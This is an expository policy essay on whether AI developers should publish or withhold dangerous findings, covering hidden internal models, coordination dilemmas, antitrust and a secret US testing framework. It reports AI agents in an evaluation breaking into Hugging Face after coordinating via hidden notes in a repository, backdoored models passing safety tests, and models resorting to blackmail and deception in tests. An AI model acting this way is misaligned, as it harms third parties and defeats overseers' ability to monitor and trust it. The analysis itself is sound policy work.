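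An incident in July 2026 supports Kokotajlo's concern about hidden models. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a conference talk in which two OpenAI researchers traced the attack back to early May. Agents in tests of an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository, and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up work. Warning signs therefore existed inside OpenAI about two months before the break-in. Outsiders could not have seen them without access to the company's records, and announcing the model's existence would not have changed that.

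### Defenders who cannot prepare

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) examines models that companies use only internally. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could win a gold medal at the most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Delaney and Acharya accept that companies need time to test a model before selling it. But they expect companies to keep more of their best models to themselves as AI gets better at research, because selling those models would help competitors with their research too.

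One proposal is to use the months before a release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything similar, as Anthropic's partners later did with Mythos Preview. This works only if the developer tells defenders what the model can do, and some defenders are ordinary members of the public. For example, a description of Japanese balloon bombs would have been enough to warn the picnickers who found one in 1945.

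Spies can still steal a model that is kept from the public, and they have more reason to steal it than one that anybody can rent. Delaney and Acharya also worry about sabotage. In 2024 researchers trained models that passed safety tests but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. If someone tampered this way with a model that helps build its successors, the fault could spread to all of them. The company's security staff might miss it, and outsiders could not check for it because they would not know the model existed.

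### Companies that escape pressure

Customers, legislators and investors can object only to what they know about. Representative Casar, for example, objected after Axios reported AI employees' fears. Delaney and Acharya add that officials cannot set rules for models that a company keeps secret from them. They compare internal models to dangerous pathogens in a laboratory, which must follow safety rules even though it sells nothing to the public.

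Silence can also keep useful safety research from spreading. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. There are innocent reasons for this, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the fact that many results are minor. But when a company withholds a good safety technique, other teams waste effort rediscovering it, and competitors may build equally powerful models without it. Makers of self-driving cars have had a similar problem. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

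A company that publishes may suffer for it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, and many news articles presented this as a fault peculiar to Claude. According to Delaney and Acharya, Anthropic tested 16 leading models, and all of them engaged in deception and even blackmail when it served their goals. The companies that had said nothing avoided most of the bad publicity, which gave them a reason to stay quiet next time.

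### The case for silence

Some methods are so easy to copy that publishing them gives everyone the capability. A competitor could learn the main lesson of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper from a single sentence. Even safety research can advance capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models follow human wishes. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more powerful models.

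Silence is also easier to defend when nobody can repair the weakness quickly. Software is comparatively easy to fix, yet maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If a model could design a new pathogen, defenders might need to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine.

Announcements can also start or speed up a race, as Joliot's neutron estimate did in 1939 by prompting official research in Britain and Germany. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify competition and reward whoever cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he came to believe AI developers were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does, as Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

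Kokotajlo's reply is persuasive about large competitors and powerful states, but less so about everyone else. A criminal group has no spies at OpenAI and might learn of a capability only from an announcement. The reply would also be weaker if developers agreed to slow down, because they would no longer be racing at full speed and a surprising announcement could tempt one of them to speed up again. He says he is not confident in his argument and even less confident in his policy proposals.

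### When does a delay help?

Whether silence reduces the danger depends largely on how long others take to replicate a capability and how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose attackers would acquire a capability four months after the first developer, and defenders need six months from the day they hear of it. Suppose also that announcing the capability, without the method, would encourage others to pursue it, so that attackers would acquire it after three months instead.

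| What the developer does | When attackers have the capability | When defenders are ready | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 |
| Tells nobody | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
| Announces the capability and gives defenders the details | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 |
| Tells only the defenders | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 |

In this example, complete silence delays the dangerous period but does not shorten it, because defenders start work only when the attacks begin. Warning defenders privately leaves the shortest period of exposure, and announcing the capability adds a month. But an announcement may bring defenders more money, staff and attention. If that cut their preparation from six months to five, the period of exposure would be the same as with private warnings.

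If defenders need five years, however, a private warning would leave 56 months of exposure, compared with 60 if the developer published everything. Lengthening the replication lag would then matter far more than starting the defence early, which favours silence about anything that would help attackers catch up. Private warnings also work only if there are few enough defenders to tell privately. Anthropic could brief about 50 organisations about Mythos Preview, but the owners of every vulnerable computer have to install the patches.

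### Can a developer publish some things and withhold others?

Kokotajlo now treats openness as several separate choices rather than a single choice between publishing everything and hiding everything. He wants the public to know that the latest systems exist and what they can do, and to be able to criticise the people in charge of them. He also wants scientists to be able to study the models, but would withhold the weights to keep them from terrorists. Most people who defend silence want to protect methods and artefacts such as weights, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

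Disclosing that a capability exists usually does more good than harm, because people outside the company can then ask questions and prepare. The exception is a finding that others can easily reproduce once they know it is possible. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper on its method. DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement, but the announcement let every competitor know that the approach worked.

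A capability's level is also usually worth publishing, because officials and customers need it to decide how worried to be. The developer doesn't have to publish everything it measured. A company can say how often its model breaks into test systems without listing which real products are easiest to attack.

A technique that makes models more capable is a good candidate for secrecy, whereas a technique for detecting deception is more useful if every developer has it. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, do not fit neatly into either group. Artefacts such as trained models are simpler to handle, because a developer can let researchers query a model over a monitored connection without handing over its weights.

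### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its models' level in Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They show how well its models since GPT-3.5 have predicted text after pre-training but before any further training for particular tasks.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score it, researchers run it on text it was not trained on and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity; lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a random choice between two equally likely tokens.

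The table converts OpenAI's approximate figures on the usual assumption that they use natural logarithms. The typical probability is a geometric mean.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
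| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Above about 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| The next range | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that this number will stay informative after today's tests become too easy, because new abilities have repeatedly appeared as it fell. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score, so researchers can use the figures to anticipate new abilities but not to predict what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models become more aware that they are being tested.

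The essay also discloses that OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026, mostly because of long-term research and spending on compute, and to a smaller extent automation, and that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research would keep up.

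He therefore proposes that developers agree on a common limit, set by perplexity and other measures, and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. The payments news site PYMNTS notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

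Competitors can now see more clearly how far ahead or behind they are, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged. But they would not learn from the figures how to improve their own models, and at least one company responded by publishing its own figures. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same test, close to the score of the pre-trained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft was unusually well placed to make the comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens the same way. Anthropic, which had recently listed its shares, may have had to wait until mid-December to publish because securities law makes new disclosures risky soon after a listing.

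### Doubts about comparing companies

Other developers cannot simply compare their log-perplexity scores with OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. The company that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens gets a log-perplexity of 0.80, while the one that splits it into 1,800 gets 0.58 and appears much closer to any fixed limit, although its model is no better.

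The obvious correction, which Suleyman suggested, is to divide by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that adjusting the measure would not be hard and that they had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

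Most outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because it uses OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI chose that code because it relies on that measure most to track pre-training. Pachocki admits that the score is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on, and that companies train on different mixtures of data. He still thinks developers could find a fair way to compare models if they made transparency a goal.

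Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after pre-training, which Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses. On OpenAI's chart, the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI changed how it splits text in between, which may distort the comparison, but much of the progress came from teaching models to reason. A limit on pre-training alone would not have restrained that progress. Pachocki also says that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small gains near it may bring large leaps in ability.

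Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily cheat by making its model's perplexity worse without much harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agreed that a limit on pre-training would not be enough. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also doubted that a low score proves a model is accurate. For now, the figures are better evidence of how fast OpenAI is moving than of which company is ahead.

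### Telling only governments and evaluators

A developer that does not want to alert its competitors can share a sensitive finding with a restricted audience. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require companies to report on their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests some models before release, could start testing earlier in their development. In return, the government could warn companies about foreign hackers and help them resist attacks that no private firm could handle alone.

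This would bring in outside expertise without publishing a method or releasing weights. It would not resolve the concern in Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project essay, which predicts that leaders of a secret AGI project would choose to tell the White House. A president who already knew would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor, and could use the government's power to discredit them. A law that protects reports to officials is less useful if senior officials are helping to keep the secret.

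Kokotajlo proposes a much wider audience, with companies giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish a safety case, a document that explains why they believe a system is safe, and let employees criticise it publicly without prior approval. Once a model reached a set score on certain tests, its developer would have to publish its best internal results. At the illustrative leak rate of one a year for every 200 people, 10,000 researchers would produce about 50 leaks a year. The model's abilities would in effect be public, as he intends, but any truly dangerous discovery the researchers made would also be hard to contain.

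### The secret American testing framework

The Trump administration has set up a restricted form of disclosure, a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials finished it by the beginning of August, following the executive order of 2 June 2026. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, and said they would not release it.

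The public knows about the framework mainly from anonymous accounts. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials want developers to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, so a review could start months after a company began using a model internally. Delaney and Acharya worry most about this period of internal use. Open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that concern Washington, appear to be outside the framework.

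Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell what the reviewers tested or whether they found anything wrong, so the reviewers' approval gives the public little reason for confidence.

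The secrecy may also undermine the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about. Smaller developers also told Nolan that customers might prefer models that appear to have government approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

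The administration argues that some tests concern national security and could contain classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* added that even if materials are unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". National security justifies hiding test details that would help an attacker. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Publishing the criteria could help a developer prepare its model to pass, but the large companies at the briefing already have that advantage.

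On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the records. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

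On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* points out that the government refused despite the September agreement. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality, a cybersecurity law and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. It said it could not separate out any part of a record for release. As of 6 November, no court was known to have ruled on these claims.

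The refusal still disclosed something, because the government had to supply an index of what it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May that the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are emails and a letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" officials had cleared for early access to a model.

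Those messages began on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the index, the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted. This fits both OpenAI's account that it shared names with the government and the press report that customers needed clearance, but the summary does not link any message to OpenAI.

### A signed and dated record of each decision

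A developer or government could keep dangerous details secret but let others challenge its decision to withhold them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed in July 2026 that the review committee choose one of four levels of disclosure and record its choice. The last column of the table gives cases that roughly resemble each level.

| Level | What researchers release | Similar case |
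|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | GPT-2 from November 2019 |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details | Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The AI-designed protein sequences |
| Delayed release | The fact that they are withholding something and why, with the material to follow | Anthropic's ledger of software flaws |

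The committee would have to complete and sign a five-part form. The form would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access could reduce it. It would also give the level of disclosure and a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. If any part were missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.

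The public log would show the level, the date for reconsideration and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date for reconsideration had passed. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

The requirements grow stricter as the stakes rise. A company that claims its technique reduces the risk of catastrophic failure would have to include a named external reviewer. If a company relies on a claim to justify releasing a model, a standing body would have to decide and keep minutes. The paper compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and reports of harmful effects but not how they make a drug.

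The government's index of AI records resembles the proposed log in listing dates, page counts and reasons, but it gives no date for reconsideration, and officials produced it only after a lawsuit. The proposed log would provide this kind of information routinely and would prevent a temporary restriction from becoming permanent merely because nobody reviewed it.

The proposal is designed for researchers who publish claims about AI safety, so it would not apply to a company that kept an entire model secret. Such a company would have to extend the procedure to its unreleased models voluntarily and word the entries carefully, because even naming the kind of material withheld could reveal to a competitor what the company had found.

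## What would an agreement among AI developers need in order to hold?

A signed log can show that one developer had good reasons for withholding a finding, but it cannot stop another developer from publishing the same finding. To prevent that, competitors would have to agree to withhold it too, and each would have to keep trusting the others to do so. They may honestly disagree about how dangerous the finding is, and an outsider may discover it whatever they decide.

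### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the public good would tend to publish too much if each decided alone, because the most optimistic one would decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

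In their model, N people each know the finding. Publishing it has a true value to the world, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with some random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. If each person has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful finding worth publishing, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

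In the main example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. One developer acting alone would then publish the harmful finding 16% of the time.

| Developers who know the finding | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 12 | 87% |
| 20 | 97% |

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and once worked together will often make the same mistake, which makes a lone optimist less likely. But the model leaves out money and prestige, which give real developers more reasons to publish.

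### Proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward acting. The simplest way is to share their evidence and try to reach a consensus, although sharing it may spread the dangerous information.

A developer can also correct its own judgement without consulting the others. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others have stayed silent, and their silence suggests that it has missed a reason not to publish. In a version of the model where findings are as likely to be beneficial as harmful, each of two developers should publish only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1. To apply this rule, a developer needs a rough idea of how many others have the finding.

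Alternatively, developers can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. A vote follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one. If a vote is impractical, each developer can try to predict the result and act on that prediction.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse applies fully only to people who naively follow their own judgement, though it is often treated as a problem for everyone. In its example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper would be harmful. Harmful and beneficial papers are equally common, and publishing a harmful one is as bad as withholding a beneficial one. A rational person who thinks the paper is beneficial would publish it only about 15% of the time. They would not always stay silent, because if everyone did, nobody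 could infer the others' opinions from their silence.

The same assumptions give the following error rates.

| How the 15 people decide | Chance of publishing a harmful paper | Chance of suppressing a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Practically zero |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning more than halves the risk of publishing a harmful paper, but a vote reduces it far more. Developers can hold a vote only if they know who else has the finding, so they have a strong reason to set up a procedure before anyone needs it.

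Who votes also matters. A vote limited to those who could publish excludes the public, who would bear most of the harm, and any developer who avoided a line of research because it seemed too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a party should vote if it intends to ignore the result.

Giving every member a veto over publication would create the opposite problem. The most pessimistic member would decide, and the group would suppress too many findings. A member that profited from secrecy could also veto a finding for that reason and claim to be acting out of caution.

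### Has acting alone usually done harm?

History provides the strongest evidence against a principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that progress often came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg would probably have kept the Pentagon Papers secret if he had deferred to the others who had access to them. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it "embarrassing" that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

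*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding. It says those who favour silence should instead argue from the specific harm a finding could do. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which is weaker among scientists today.

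The 2013 draft considered another objection, which the published version largely omits. A norm of conformity makes it easier for powerful groups to coordinate, and the public may be better off if they can't. The draft's example was a cartel of mafia bosses. The objection could also apply to AI developers, which are rich companies that might agree to hide something their customers would want to know.

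Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions usually contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. By this reasoning, an agreement among developers should cover only findings whose release nobody could correct afterwards.

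### How a large agreement unravels

A developer may also break an agreement because it expects another party to. Suppose, for illustration, that it gains 1 in credit and publicity by publishing. It loses 3 if its disclosure alone ends the secret, but nothing if another party also discloses. It believes that each of the other parties will stay silent with probability 0.9, independently of the rest.

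With three parties, the chance that both of the others stay silent is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The expected loss from publishing is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, which is more than the gain, so the developer stays silent. With 12 parties and an equally dangerous finding, the chance that all 11 others stay silent is 0.31. The expected loss falls to 0.94, which is less than the gain, so the developer publishes.

The next table shows how the expected loss changes with the developer's confidence in the others. It publishes wherever the figure is below 1.

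| Parties | 95% confidence in each | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.43 | 1.92 |
| 6 | 2.32 | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

With three parties, each would stay silent unless its confidence in the others fell below about 58%. With twelve, that threshold rises to slightly more than 90%. Even a false rumour that one member is preparing a paper could therefore break up the larger group, because members who expect a breach may publish first and so cause one.

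Small changes to the incentives can prevent this. A penalty of 0.1 for every member that publishes, whether or not the secret is already out, would raise the loss from publishing in the group of 12 from 0.94 to 1.04, and the developer would stay silent. Guaranteeing credit to the original discoverer could have the same effect by reducing the gain from publishing early. Breit offered such a guarantee in 1940 when he promised physicists that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates.

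The numbers are invented, and real developers watch each other instead of deciding independently. But many of their employees recognise the pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what to do. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

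### How much time can silence buy?

Withholding a finding can delay a capability's spread only until somebody else works out the same thing, so the value of doing so depends on the replication lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others matching it. For example, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek still previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and released R1 two months after that. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek explained that it had rewarded the model for reaching correct answers that a program could check.

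The lag was therefore about four months from OpenAI's announcement, but at least 14 months from the first reports of the project, then called Q*, in November 2023. The difference may partly reflect what Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls a "four minute mile" effect, after the record that other runners soon matched once Roger Bannister had set it. When one company shows that something is possible, its competitors put more effort into repeating it. Several did so within months of o1, sometimes with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

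The announcement may have mattered less than this timing suggests. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in the same week as R1. Both companies were probably already close to the method. DeepSeek may also have copied some of OpenAI's results. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether it had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models.

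Other evidence suggests that withholding findings delays others by months rather than years. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated a gap of about a year. These estimates are averages for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could take less time to copy, or much longer.

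A competitor that learns the whole method at once would still face some delay. It may have to train a new model, which Epoch AI supposes could take three months, and run experiments to find out what works. It is also limited by how much compute it has. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for a gap that large.

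Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, is a more useful shortcut. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Competitors need access to the stronger model, so a developer that hides its method but sells the model still lets them distill it. Restricting the model too would keep competitors behind for longer, but paying customers would have to go without it.

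Independent discovery limits what an agreement can gain, however well its members keep the secret. Suppose one outside team would take 24 months on average to make the discovery, with the same chance of success each month. With three such teams working separately, the first success would come after about eight months on average, with six after four months, and with 12 after two. With six teams, complete silence would keep the finding secret on average for no longer than R1 took to follow o1, even though o1's capability was public knowledge.

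### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main existing agreement between frontier developers concerns sharing findings, not withholding them. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- flaws that could compromise a model, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and tampered training data;
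- threats, such as groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems.

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried out an information-sharing arrangement. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Without such a limit, a warning about one company's dangerous capability could show its competitors what to build next.

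The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its full text. The summaries do not specify whether or how quickly a member must report a finding, or what happens if another member misuses the information. They also do not mention any promise to keep findings from the public. The Forum issued a progress update in February 2026 and a longer brief in May. The brief says that the first year's sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any. The Forum now wants to include more developers and explore sharing with governments.

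Members have also used the Forum to protect their business. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were exchanging information to detect unauthorised distillation. This has a safety purpose, since copied models may lack the original safeguards, but it also protects revenue. US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The commercial benefit probably makes cooperation easier to sustain, but it gives outsiders another reason to want to see the agreement's terms.

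OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a separate body to set safety standards. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to create it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Such a body could in principle also hold votes on whether to publish a finding.

### Would antitrust law allow developers to agree on silence?

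Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to withhold a finding makes no agreement. The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 rely on this distinction. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to one company slowing down for safety or to companies asking Congress for an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

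Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing the companies behind them and want to represent other subscribers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that most of the companies' coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and the heads of the other companies endorsed it. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that public endorsements of an essay amounted to an agreement, whereas a signed pact to withhold research would clearly be one.

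Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. A safety benefit does not fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that courts can weigh greater safety against lost competition. Others in the survey thought the ordinary rules could already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. Most opposed a special exemption but wanted government guidance.

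Companies currently have little guidance on which collaborations are safe from antitrust prosecution. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on this in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article. The article adds that the research group ICLE recommended a threshold for research collaborations of 25% of the market. That would be of little use here, because an agreement to withhold findings needs most of the leading developers, and together they would almost certainly exceed 25%.

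Developers could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured this. But a letter would not prevent customers from suing, as they already have over the alleged slowdown.

The companies disagree about whether they need the waiver that Amodei requested. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* attributes a similar view to OpenAI's Chris Lehane. Both positions may be right, because discussing safety standards carries less legal risk than agreeing to hold back a product.

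An agreement to withhold a method for misusing models would probably be easier to defend than a joint slowdown, because members could still compete on price and quality. It would be much harder to defend if the method also made models cheaper or more capable. Members would then be jointly denying smaller competitors a useful technique, and calling it dangerous might look like an excuse.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

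Developers outside the agreement could still publish the same finding. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and most of their models are open-weight. If such a model has a dangerous capability, releasing it gives everyone that capability, and other developers then achieve little by withholding their papers.

Chinese developers also have little reason to help an agreement aimed at keeping them behind. In his essay, Amodei openly discussed widening America's lead over China. The state newspaper China Daily described the proposal as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. China Daily speaks for a government that has an interest in catching up, but the weakness it describes is real. The organisers of the 1939 fission agreement had the same problem with Germany and the Soviet Union,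 which they never invited.

An agreement would need to cover developers of both open and closed models, because companies change their release policies. Epoch AI reports that Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason, while Alibaba and Meta have moved towards closed releases. Membership would have to depend on what a developer can build, and organisers would need to review the membership often.

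Outsiders could still join a less sensitive part of the arrangement. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a similar split for government AI safety institutes. They would share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents by default but keep model weights and the results of tests on unreleased models within a smaller group. She warns that leaked test results could point competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

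Developers could apply the same division. A broad group, including Chinese companies, could agree on which kinds of findings are dangerous and whom to warn about them, while a few companies exchanged the findings themselves. A company that came across a hazard on its own would then be more likely to recognise it. McMillan and Abelson published their step towards plutonium in 1940 because they had not seen its connection to a bomb.

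### Terms that would help an agreement last

An agreement should include every developer likely to make the discovery while secrecy is still useful, and as few others as possible. In a small group, an agreement can hold despite more mistrust, and a leak is less likely because fewer people know the secret. If a dozen companies could make the discovery within a few months, the group is probably too large for an agreement to hold, and its members would do better to spend the time warning defenders.

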